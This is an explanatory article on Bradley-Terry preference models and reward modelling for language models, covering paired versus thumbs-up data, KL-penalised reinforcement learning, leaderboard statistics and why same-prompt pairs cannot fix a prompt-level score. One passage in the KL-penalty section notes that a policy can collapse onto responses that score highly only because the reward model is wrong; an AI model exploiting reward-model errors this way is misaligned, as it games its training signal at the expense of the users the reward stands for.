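# Bradley-Terry Preference Models and Learning from Single Accept-or-Reject Labels

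## Background: human judgments as training data for language models

A Bradley-Terry preference model infers a hidden score for each item from people's choices between two items. Developers of language models use it to learn from human judgments. People compare two answers to the same question, and a separate network learns to score the chosen answers higher. Most chatbot users rarely make such comparisons. They see one answer and occasionally press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These single labels also carry information about what people want, but they require other methods because each label depends on both the answer and what the person expected for that question.

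### Why predicting text is not enough

During pretraining, the first and usually the largest phase of training a language model, developers adjust the network to give high probability to each next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. The result, called a base model, continues text whether or not the continuation answers anything. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a law against internet gambling and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the Llama model further, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

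Developers can do part of this through imitation, by training the base model to reproduce many good answers. But somebody has to write those answers, and an open-ended question may have many acceptable ones. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that a rater can often say which of two answers is safer or more helpful without being able to write the ideal answer. Imitation also gives the model only examples to copy, while a judgment on a whole answer can mark it as something to avoid. Lambert counts this among the main advantages of training on feedback.

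The prompt, x, is the input to the model, including any earlier turns of the conversation, and the response, y, is one output that the model produces for it. The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions. Here, a whole response counts as one action. The notation π(y | x) means the probability that the policy produces response y to prompt x. This is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, so developers can calculate it for any response, even one that a different model wrote. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before the current phase of training.

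The reward, r(x, y), is a single number that represents how good response y is to prompt x. Researchers cannot observe this score, but they assume it lies behind people's judgments. A reward model is a network trained on those judgments to predict the score for any prompt and response. Zhao warns that the reward is a modelling device and that human values need not fit on a single scale.

### The usual training sequence

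*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern that most later work extends or simplifies. The team at OpenAI trained GPT-3, a base model, in three steps to produce a family of models called InstructGPT.

1. Supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good responses, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
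2. Reward modelling. For about 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The team trained a reward model to give the preferred response in each pair the higher score.
3. Reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model wrote responses to about 31,000 further prompts, this time without human labels. The reward model scored each response, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) raised the probability of responses that scored well.

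The contractors preferred the output of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But two contractors made the same choice only about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. Any model of such data therefore has to predict the probability of a choice, because some choices would remain uncertain even to someone who knew the responses perfectly.

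Training recipes in 2026 are longer. Lambert describes the three-step sequence as the foundation of post-training, which covers everything developers do to a model after pretraining. The Tülu 3 recipe used about a million demonstrations and as many preference pairs, then added a round of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Some later recipes train separate models for different skills, then combine what they learned in a single model. Other AI models now supply many of the comparisons that people used to make, but the mathematics of learning from a comparison is the same. Human judgment matters most where no program can check the result, as with tone, clarity or the usefulness of advice.

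### Reward minus a price for change

In the reinforcement-learning step, developers look for the policy that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expected reward is the average score of the policy's own responses over a collection of prompts. Maximizing it alone would push the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest.

The second part penalizes the new policy for moving away from the reference policy. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a given prompt x, it is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over every response y that the new policy might give, weighted by the new policy's probabilities. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree exactly, and large when the new policy often gives responses that the reference policy would almost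 never give.

The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each of them half the time. Its expected reward is 0.5 and its divergence from itself is zero. A new policy that gives the better response 90% of the time has an expected reward of 0.9 and a divergence of about 0.37 (with natural logarithms, as throughout). With β at 0.1, the penalty is only 0.04, so the objective rises from 0.5 to 0.86. With β at 2, the penalty is 0.74 and the objective falls to 0.16. The best policy for that β gives the better response only about 62% of the time.

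Training penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy because the reward model is an estimate fitted to a limited set of responses. Its scores are fairly reliable close to those responses, but far from them they are guesses. Zhao explains that without the penalty, a policy can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. The penalty also helps to preserve the reference policy's fluency and ability to follow instructions.

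### Two kinds of record

Human judgments used to train language models come in two formats, which Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) compare in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*. Each record in paired data contains a prompt, two responses and a preference between them, while each record in single-label data contains a prompt, one response and a verdict on that response.

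| | Paired data | Single-label data |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt? | How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt? |
| Response | A: Blot it, then soak it in cold water with detergent. B: Wash it at 90 degrees. | Blot it, then soak it in cold water with detergent. |
| Label | A preferred to B | Thumbs-up |

A paired record shows that A was preferred to B, but not whether A was good. As Lambert notes, the chosen response may simply be the less incorrect of two incorrect ones. A single-label record contains a verdict on one response, but does not show how another response to the same question would have fared. The next record usually does not provide that comparison either, because users type their own questions. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes this as the defining feature of the format, in which each thumbs-up or thumbs-down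 applies to one prompt and one response, and no two records need to share a prompt.

Paid annotators produce most paired data. Each comparison requires generating a second response and paying someone to read both. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small, with deliveries spread over about six weeks and much of the early data likely to be discarded. Richemond and colleagues add that the work gets harder as models improve, because two strong responses are difficult to tell apart.

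Ordinary users produce most single labels, without pay, by judging responses that the system had to write anyway. Users sometimes compare responses too. ChatGPT has at times shown its users two responses and asked them to pick one, and the public website Arena collects votes between the outputs of anonymous models. But Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) observe in *UXBench* that people typically deal with one response at a time in everyday use.

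Single labels are plentiful in total but rare per message. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) followed 372 software developers at Google who used an AI assistant inside their programming tool. Over nine weeks, the developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 conversation turns, or 0.6%. The researchers' explanation is that people at work see little reason to stop and press a button. Hong and colleagues counted 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant.

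Volume makes up for this at a large company. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) uses the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a response. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, but the team still built a training set of a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts. At one heart per thousand messages, 100,000 different hearts correspond to about 100 million messages, far more than any team of annotators could read. However, a response counted as a "no" whenever the user had not added a heart, so most of the negative labels come from users who gave no feedback and may have been content.

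The two formats thus tend to record different people's judgments. Annotators follow written guidelines, and Han and colleagues argue that the results may not reflect what everyday users care about. Users are untrained, and some deliberately give misleading feedback. However, annotators could also give single verdicts. When a method that uses one kind of data outperforms a method that uses the other, the cause may be the format or the people who gave the judgments.

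### From scores to yes-or-no labels

A reward can be any number, while a label has only two values. Almost every method for either format uses the same simple function to connect the two.

If an event has probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), and its log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.5 means odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. A probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 (three to one) and log-odds of about 1.1. Log-odds run from minus infinity to plus infinity, so a score with no upper or lower limit can stand for them directly. The logistic function makes the return journey, from log-odds z to a probability:

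σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The logistic function gives σ(0) = 0.5, σ(2) ≈ 0.88 and σ(−2) ≈ 0.12. Its curve is steepest at zero and flattens at both ends. Raising the score from 0 to 1 increases the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from 3 to 4 increases the probability only from 0.95 to 0.98.

To train a model on yes-or-no labels, developers also need a measure of how badly its probabilities fit the labels people gave. The standard choice is binary cross-entropy. The loss for each record is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label that occurred, and training minimizes the average loss over all records. If a model gives a thumbs-up a probability of 0.9, its loss is 0.11 when the label is a thumbs-up and 2.30 when it is a thumbs-down. A model that always answers 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 every time. Because confident mistakes produce large losses,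 the average over many records is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies.

The logistic function can model both paired comparisons and single accept-or-reject labels, because whether a person chose A over B and whether they accepted a response are both yes-or-no questions. The two formats differ in the number that goes into the function. For a pair, the Bradley-Terry model uses the difference between the two rewards. A single response has only one reward, and a person who accepts or rejects it must be judging it by some standard of their own, which the data does not include.

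That standard can vary with the prompt. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often use them to end a chat warmly. An excellent answer to a tax question is therefore less likely to get a heart than an equally good answer in one of those conversations. If the user had chosen between two answers to the tax question, this disadvantage would have applied to both and cancelled out. With only one answer, the label reflects both the type of prompt and the quality that developers want to measure.

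## The Bradley-Terry model: from comparisons to hidden scores

Psychologists and statisticians worked out the mathematics of paired comparisons decades before anyone applied it to language models. They wanted to score things that no instrument can measure, such as handwriting quality, chess skill or the taste of roast pork.

### Origins in psychology, chess and taste tests

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone started from the fact that a person who repeatedly compares the same two handwriting specimens does not always choose the same one. He concluded that the impression a specimen makes fluctuates around a typical value. The closer the typical values of two specimens are, the more often these fluctuations reverse their order, so the proportion of choices in favour of one specimen measures the distance between their typical values.

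The mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked on a similar problem in chess. In *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, Zermelo (1929) wanted to rate players fairly when a tournament had broken off early and some had played more games than others. Counting wins, the usual method, fails there, and it also understates large differences in skill. Zermelo imagined a champion who enters a tournament with many amateurs, in which everyone plays everyone else once. The champion wins every game and the average amateur wins about half, so the champion's score is only about twice the average amateur's, however weak the amateurs are. Zermelo instead gave each player a positive number, the playing strength, and assumed that two players' chances of winning a game are in proportion to their strengths.

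In *Introductory note to 1928*, Glickman calls Zermelo's paper far ahead of its time and describes the field as mostly dormant for the next 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same model in 1952, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's work. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) traces the interest in paired comparisons to experiments on taste and smell, where the senses tire and small numbers of samples are easier to judge. In one example from 1952, two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three different diets. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the formula again from a rule about how choices should change when options are added or removed. The Elo ratings of chess players, which American organizers adopted in the early 1960s, have the same basis.

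### Two ways to write the model

In its original form, the model gives each item i a strength p_i, which must be positive. The probability that i wins a comparison with j is

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

The odds that i beats j are therefore p_i / p_j. An item three times as strong as its rival wins at odds of 3 to 1, or 75% of the time.

The second form replaces each strength with its natural logarithm, r_i = log p_i. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by p_i gives 1 / (1 + p_j / p_i), and p_j / p_i equals exp(−(r_i − r_j)), so

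P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j)

Here σ is the logistic function, and the difference between the two scores is the log-odds that i wins. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes Bradley and Terry's advice to judge differences between items on the logarithmic scale. On that scale, equal gaps mean equal odds. A gap of 1.1 means odds of about 3 to 1, whether the scores are 0 and 1.1 or 50 and 51.1. Language model researchers use this form almost exclusively, because a network can output any number, positive or negative. When the items are responses to a prompt, the score r_i is the reward.

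### Deriving the formula from noisy judgments

The logistic function follows from a simple account of how people compare things. Suppose a judge perceives the value of item i as r_i + ε_i, where r_i is the item's true score and ε_i is random noise. The judge perceives the value of item j as r_j + ε_j, with separate noise, and picks the item with the higher perceived value. Economists call this a random utility model. Item i wins whenever ε_j < ε_i + d, where d = r_i − r_j.

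The result depends on the distribution of the noise. Suppose both noise terms independently follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Each term then falls below z with probability exp(−exp(−z)), and we can derive the probability that i wins in three steps.

1. Fix ε_i at some value z. Item i wins if ε_j is below z + d, which has probability exp(−exp(−(z + d))).
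2. Average this probability over all values of z, weighting each by the Gumbel density, exp(−z) · exp(−exp(−z)).
3. Substitute u = exp(−z). The average becomes the integral of exp(−u · (1 + exp(−d))) for u from zero to infinity, which equals 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

The last expression is σ(d), the Bradley-Terry probability. In other words, the difference between two independent Gumbel variables follows a logistic distribution.

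With Gaussian noise (a bell curve), the same account leads to Thurstone's model. The difference between two independent Gaussian variables, each with standard deviation s, is also Gaussian, with standard deviation s√2. So i wins with probability Φ(d / (s√2)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports a psychological argument for each choice of noise. If a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, its noise is approximately Gaussian. If it is the strongest of them, the noise often approaches a Gumbel distribution.

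Bradley found that the two models give very similar results, so the choice between them matters little in practice. Their predictions differ noticeably only when one item is very likely to beat the other. If A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 99% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that C will beat A about once in 9,800 comparisons, while Thurstone's model predicts about once in 600,000. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) attributes the preference for the logistic form to its mathematical convenience and a better fit to data.

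Thurstone attributed the noise to a single observer whose impressions vary from one occasion to the next. Sun and colleagues attribute it to disagreement among annotators who each hold fixed opinions, so the randomness comes from who receives the pair. A probability of 75% may therefore describe one person who wavers or a population in which three out of four people would always choose the first response. If each pair is judged only once, the two cases look the same in the data.

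Noise that adds equally to both items' perceived values does not change the comparison. Thurstone observed that a judge in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both handwriting specimens. If the mood adds the same amount m to each perceived value, the comparison is between r_i + m + ε_i and r_j + m + ε_j, and m cancels. A prompt term, the part of a score that depends only on the prompt, cancels for the same reason.

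### A worked example with three items

Suppose that A beats B at odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C at odds of 2 to 1. Nobody has compared A with C. Under the Bradley-Terry model the odds multiply, because

(p_A / p_B) × (p_B / p_C) = p_A / p_C

A must therefore beat C at odds of 6 to 1, a probability of 6/7, or 0.857. If we set C's strength to 1, B's strength is 2 and A's is 6, and the scores are the logarithms of these strengths.

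| Item | Strength p | Score r |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1.79 |
| B | 2 | 0.69 |
| C | 1 | 0 |

The gap between A and B is 1.10, and σ(1.10) is 0.75, which matches the starting probability. The gap between A and C is 1.79, and σ(1.79) is 0.857. With the same two starting probabilities, Thurstone's model gives 0.865 for A and C.

This prediction is much more specific than a ranking alone would allow. Someone who believed only that A is better than B and B is better than C might expect A to beat C at least 75% of the time, but would have no reason to predict 86% rather than 80% or 95%. Hamilton and colleagues show that the whole model follows from the multiplication rule. If odds multiply this way for every three items, each item must have a score, and the log-odds of one item beating another must be the difference between their scores.

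The Bradley-Terry model greatly reduces how many numbers must be estimated from the data. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, point out that n items form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each of which could have its own probability, while the model has only n − 1 free numbers. It replaces three probabilities with two score gaps for three items, and 8,385 probabilities with 129 gaps for 130 items.

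Luce's rule extends the model to choices among more than two items. The probability of choosing an item is its strength divided by the total strength of the available items. Among A, B and C, people choose A with probability 6/9, B with 2/9 and C with 1/9. Without C, they choose A with probability 6/8 and B with 2/8. People are three times as likely to choose A as B whether or not C is available.

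### What the model assumes

Four assumptions lie behind these calculations.

1. A single number describes each item. It is the same for every judge and every occasion, and the model treats all disagreement between people as noise around it.
2. The probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the two scores, through the logistic function. It makes no difference whether both items are excellent or both are poor, or which of them the judge saw first.
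3. Other options have no effect. The odds between A and B stay the same whatever else the judge could have chosen.
4. Judgments are independent. Once the scores are known, the result of one comparison carries no information about the noise in another.

### Finding the scores that fit the choices

The assumption of independence makes the model easy to fit, because the probability of a whole set of results is simply the product of the probabilities of the individual results. Zermelo chose the strengths that make this product as large as possible, so that the results that occurred become as likely as they can be. Statisticians call the method maximum likelihood. With scores in place of strengths, it means maximizing the sum, over all comparisons, of

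log σ(r_winner − r_loser)

The negative average of these terms is the binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no labels, so maximizing the likelihood and minimizing this loss give the same scores.

Raising an item's score improves the fit for every comparison it won and worsens the fit for every comparison it lost. These effects balance when the item's expected number of wins under the model equals its actual number of wins. Zermelo derived this condition for every player in a tournament. The resulting equations generally can't be solved with a direct formula, but a computer can start with equal scores and adjust them repeatedly until they stop changing.

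Bradley analyzes a taste test of four versions of a product, using data that Otto Dykstra published in 1960. Tasters made 372 comparisons, but none between products 3 and 4. In the table below, the strengths add up to 1, and each score is the logarithm of a product's strength divided by product 1's strength.

| Product | Comparisons | Wins | Strength | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 251 | 66 | 0.108 | 0 |
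| 2 | 261 | 205 | 0.519 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 117 | 56 | 0.229 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 115 | 45 | 0.143 | 0.28 |

Product 1 won more comparisons than product 3 but has a lower score, because it took part in more than twice as many and lost most of them. The fitted model predicts that product 1 would beat product 2 in about 24 of their 140 comparisons, and it actually won 28. Each product's total predicted wins must equal its total actual wins, and they do. Products 3 and 4 were never compared with each other, but the model predicts that product 3 would win about 62% of the time, based on their comparisons with products 1 and 2.

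### What comparisons cannot determine

Adding 100 to all four scores in the taste test would not change the differences between them or the predicted probabilities, so no number of comparisons can determine the overall level of the scores. Analysts choose the level by convention, for example by setting one item's score to zero, as in the table, or by requiring all the scores to add up to zero. Zermelo instead made the strengths add up to a fixed total, which also sets the level because multiplying every strength by a constant is the same as adding a constant to every score. Since the level is a convention, a score of zero does not mark the line between good and bad.

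Even after such a convention, the comparisons must link all the items. Suppose that one group of tasters compares only soups and another compares only cakes. Adding 5 to every soup's score would not change any prediction about these comparisons, so the data does not show how soups rank against cakes. A chain of comparisons linking soups to cakes would solve this problem. Products 3 and 4 were never compared directly, but they were linked because both were compared with product 1.

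Paired data for language models is like the soups and cakes. Both responses in a pair normally answer the same prompt, so no chain of comparisons connects the answers about wine stains to the answers about tax. Each prompt's responses therefore form at least one separate group, and each group has its own added constant. The prompt term is such a constant, so pairs cannot determine it.

An item that never loses causes a different problem, because maximum likelihood can't give it a finite score. Suppose it wins all ten of its comparisons with an opponent whose score is 0. The probability of those ten wins is 0.28 if its own score is 2, 0.94 if it is 5, and above 0.999 if it is 10. Raising the score always improves the fit. Zermelo's undefeated champion, whom the old method rated only twice as strong as an amateur, is therefore rated infinitely stronger. In the same way, an item that loses every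 comparison gets a score of minus infinity.

The scores of whole groups of items can diverge in this way too. Lester Ford gave the exact condition in 1957, as Fang and colleagues recount. Finite scores exist, and are unique apart from the added constant, only if, for every division of the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other.

The usual remedy is regularization, which penalizes extreme scores. If the fit subtracts r²/2 from the log of the probability, the item gets a score of about 1.6 with ten wins out of ten and about 3.4 with a hundred out of a hundred. The penalty keeps the score finite, but the score still rises with stronger evidence. Glickman describes a Bayesian version, in which the analyst starts from a plausible range of strengths and revises it using the results. This version also handles groups that were never compared with each other,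 although their relative positions then come entirely from the starting assumption.

### How many comparisons a leaderboard needs

Linking n items takes at least n − 1 comparisons, and random pairing takes more because some items will by chance go uncompared for a long time. Sun and colleagues give a lower limit that grows in proportion to n log n. They also cite a method that needs n log³ n, but Fang and colleagues report later work showing that maximum likelihood gives reliable scores at the n log n rate. These results give the growth rate but not the constant that multiplies it. For 130 items, n log n is about 630.

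Public leaderboards of chatbots, such as Arena's, have far more data than this. The items are language models, and each visitor's vote is one comparison between two of them. Sun and colleagues cite data from 2024 in which about 130 models had taken part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. By 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9.24 million votes, or about 43,000 per model (Arena, 2026).

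Arena collects so many votes because the best models are nearly equal. It uses the chess rating scale, on which a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. On that date Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520. A seven-point gap means the leader should win about 51% of direct comparisons between the two. Distinguishing 51% from 50% with the usual 95% confidence would take almost 10,000 of those comparisons, although votes comparing either model with others also help to estimate their scores.

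The margin of error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes about four times as many votes. A December 2025 ranking in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) gave a margin of 47 points either way for a model with 179 votes and 21 points for one with 1,111. A larger LMArena ranking from the same month still showed a margin of four points for a model with almost 75,000 votes.

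Arena still calculates its text ratings with a Bradley-Terry fit, but it now adds terms for influences other than quality. Since March 2026, it has turned some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), voters in these comparisons favoured the response on the left, and models from the organization that had produced the earlier turns of the chat had an advantage. The fit therefore estimates a separate number for each effect. For example, if b is the advantage of the left-hand position, the model on the left wins with probability σ(r_left − r_right + b), so its position no longer inflates its score.

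A leaderboard can give every model its own score because the same few hundred models are compared repeatedly. In a typical set of paired data, however, each response appears in one comparison, so n responses provide n/2 comparisons. Each response has either won or lost its only comparison, and no chain of comparisons links one pair to another. Separately fitted scores would diverge to infinity, and they would not help score a response that nobody had judged. Sun and colleagues compare scoring such a response to rating a sports team before its first match, which analysts do from features such as its players and funding. A reward model similarly calculates a response's score from its text, so each comparison also informs the scores of other responses.

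## Training a reward model on pairs

Developers train a reward model by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the scores that a network calculates.

### From two responses to one loss

Developers usually start from a language model that has already learned to imitate good responses. At each token, the model calculates a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which represents the text so far. Its final layer turns the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. Developers replace that layer with one that outputs a single score, a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the standard recipe keeps only the score at the last token, where the hidden state covers the whole response.

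*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a range of reward model sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and adds that larger models generally perform better on new responses. But Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because training one with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

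Training on one pair takes five steps.

1. The network processes the prompt and the preferred response, and outputs r_preferred.
2. The same network, with the same parameters, processes the prompt and the other response, and outputs r_other.
3. Subtraction gives the gap, d = r_preferred − r_other.
4. The logistic function turns the gap into σ(d), the probability that the network gave to the choice the annotator made.
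5. The loss is −log σ(d), and the training algorithm changes the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it.

Suppose an annotator prefers the cold-water answer about the wine stain, but the network scores it 0.3 and the hot-wash answer 0.8. The difference is −0.5, so the network gives the annotator's choice a probability of 38%, and the loss is 0.97. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 62% and the loss 0.47.

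### Logistic regression without an intercept

As in a tournament fit, this loss is the binary cross-entropy for predicting whether the annotator preferred the first response. Listing the preferred response first makes every label a yes.

Logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, predicts a probability of σ(w · f + b). Here f is a list of measured features, w holds a weight for each feature, and b is the intercept, a constant that sets the prediction when all the features are zero. Suppose the reward has the same form, w · φ(x, y) + b, where φ(x, y) lists the features of a prompt and response. Subtracting one reward from the other gives

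d = w · (φ(x, y_preferred) − φ(x, y_other))

The constant b cancels, so training on pairs is logistic regression on feature differences, with no intercept. A neural network learns its own features, but its last layer still works this way.

Omitting the intercept prevents the model from fitting the data without learning anything about the responses. Every label is a yes, so a model with an intercept could fit the data perfectly just by raising it indefinitely. With no intercept, two identical responses always get a probability of 50%, and swapping the responses changes a prediction of p to 1 − p.

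### How strongly each pair changes the scores

The slope of σ(d) is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), so the slope of −log σ(d) is −(1 − σ(d)). For the network's parameters θ, the gradient (the list of slopes that tells the training algorithm how to change each parameter) is

∇_θ loss = −(1 − σ(d)) × (∇_θ r_preferred − ∇_θ r_other)

Gradient descent raises the preferred score and lowers the other, and the gradient has the same magnitude for both. That magnitude, 1 − σ(d), is the probability that the network assigned to the annotator making the opposite choice.

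| Gap d | Probability of the actual choice | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Training thus concentrates on pairs that are difficult for the network or that it ranks the wrong way round, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* calls implicit hard-example mining. However, if an annotator carelessly mislabels an obvious pair, training treats the network's correct ranking as a serious mistake and gives the pair almost the maximum gradient weight.

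Some annotators also record how much better the preferred response is. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compares two ways to use this margin. One subtracts the margin from the score gap before applying σ, and the other multiplies the ordinary loss by the margin. If the margin is 3 and the preferred response scores 3 higher, the first method gives a loss of 0.69, the same as the ordinary loss for two equal scores, while the second gives 0.15. The paper warns that the first method's high losses could push a model away from predictions it already gets right. Both losses still depend on the scores only through their difference.

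### Learning from responses that appear only once

Statisticians could handle very sparse comparisons long before language models. Sun and colleagues recount that in 1973 Springall assumed an item's score was a weighted sum of its features, so only the weights had to be estimated from the data.

A reward model might be trained on 1,000 pairs, each about a different question. In every pair, one response opens with a direct answer and the other doesn't, and the two are otherwise equally good. If annotators choose the direct response 750 times, the best-fitting weight for directness is log(750/250), or 1.10, with a margin of error of about 0.14. Although no response appears twice, all 1,000 comparisons help estimate this weight, which applies equally to responses to a new question. A neural network learns from comparisons in the same way, but with thousands of features that nobody has named.

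A reward model's scores also predict the choices of people whose labels it wasn't trained on. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 72.4% of choices in the training groups and 69.6% in the group left out. Two contractors agreed about 73% of the time, but a reward model's accuracy can exceed that figure. If every pair of responses split the contractors 84 to 16, two contractors would agree 73% of the time, while a model that always picked the majority's choice would predict 84% of choices correctly.

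Sun, Shen and Ton's *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), the conference version of their earlier paper, proves that under four main conditions, a network trained this way can recover the true reward differences as comparisons accumulate.

1. A fixed embedding, a list of k numbers, describes each prompt and response. The true reward depends only on those numbers and varies smoothly with them.
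2. People choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and the proof limits how many pairs can have a nearly certain outcome. The fewer there are, the faster the guaranteed improvement.
3. The network becomes deeper and wider at set rates as the number of comparisons grows. Its weights stay small, and most of them are zero.
4. Training ends close to the lowest loss that such a network can reach.

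Under these conditions, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones, and the differences between predicted rewards approach the true differences over most of the range of embeddings.

The result shows that sparse comparisons can be enough in principle, but it gives little idea of how many a developer needs. The main factor in the error bound shrinks like n^(−s/(s + k)), where n is the number of comparisons, k is the number of dimensions in the embedding, and s is larger when the reward is smoother and fewer pairs are lopsided. If s is 4 and k is 10, ten times as much data cuts this factor roughly in half. If k is 1,000, which is closer to the size of a language model's hidden state, ten times as much data cuts it by less than 1%. Developers also usually train the whole network, so the embedding is not fixed, and they often stop well before the loss reaches its minimum.

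### Why same-prompt pairs cannot reveal the prompt term

Let c(x) be any function of the prompt alone. If we add it to the reward, it cancels when we take the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so the predicted probabilities and the loss don't change. In the table below, we add 5 to the scores of both answers to a tax question and keep the scores of the wine answers the same.

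| Response | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Wine, answer A | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Wine, answer B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tax, answer C | −1.0 | 4.0 |
| Tax, answer D | −3.0 | 2.0 |

Both sets of scores predict that people will prefer A to B 82% of the time and C to D 88% of the time. But the original scores rank both wine answers above both tax answers, while the new scores rank C highest. Comparing answers to the same prompt can't show which set is right, however many comparisons we collect.

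A trained network still gives every prompt some level, because it has to output a number. That level comes from the network's starting parameters and from side effects of learning to tell responses apart. A raw score is therefore not an absolute measure of quality. A score of 2 means an 88% chance of beating a response that scores 0 only if both responses are to the same prompt. The data doesn't ensure that responses scoring 0 on different prompts are equally good.

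The usual adjustments do not solve this problem because they subtract one constant from all scores, which sets the overall level but leaves the differences between prompts unchanged. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted their reward model's scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero. Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their contractors' demonstrations.

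An unknown prompt term c(x) doesn't change which policy is best in reinforcement learning, because it adds the same amount to every policy's expected reward on a given prompt. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses to one prompt is safe for the same reason. But a developer who keeps every response scoring above 2, whatever its prompt, may be selecting for prompts with a high c(x) rather than for good responses. Comparing scores from two separately trained reward models is also unsafe, since their overall levels can differ. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore uses one shared reward model whenever it compares language models.

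Comparisons between responses to different prompts would reveal the prompt term. The proof by Sun and colleagues allows such comparisons, but its guarantee covers only the kinds of pairs in the training data. If the two responses in every training pair answer the same prompt, the guarantee does not cover differences between prompts.

Sun and colleagues also tested cross-prompt comparisons, training each reward model on 40,000 simulated judgments. Each model then picked the best of 500 responses to each new prompt. Models trained on cross-prompt pairs picked better responses than models trained on same-prompt pairs, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality. However, the annotator was another reward model, and people may find it much harder to judge whether an answer about wine is better than an answer about tax.

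### When everyone agrees

If three-quarters of people prefer the first response in a pair, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is log 3, or 1.10. At that gap, the frequent small updates that widen it balance the rarer, larger ones that narrow it. If everyone prefers the first response, no updates narrow the gap, so the best gap is infinite, as is the best-fitting rating for a chess player who wins every game. The gap grows more slowly as it widens, because the updates shrink. If the two scores could move freely, each extra unit of gap would take about 2.7 times as many training steps as the one before.

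When only one annotator judges each pair, every pair in the data looks unanimous, including those that would split a larger group evenly. A network flexible enough to memorize each pair could push every reward gap towards infinity. Features shared across pairs normally prevent this. In the directness example, no single pair contains any disagreement, but 250 of the 1,000 choices favoured the less direct response, which keeps the weight on directness at 1.10. Shared features don't prevent it if one of them, or a combination of them, perfectly separates the preferred responses from the others.

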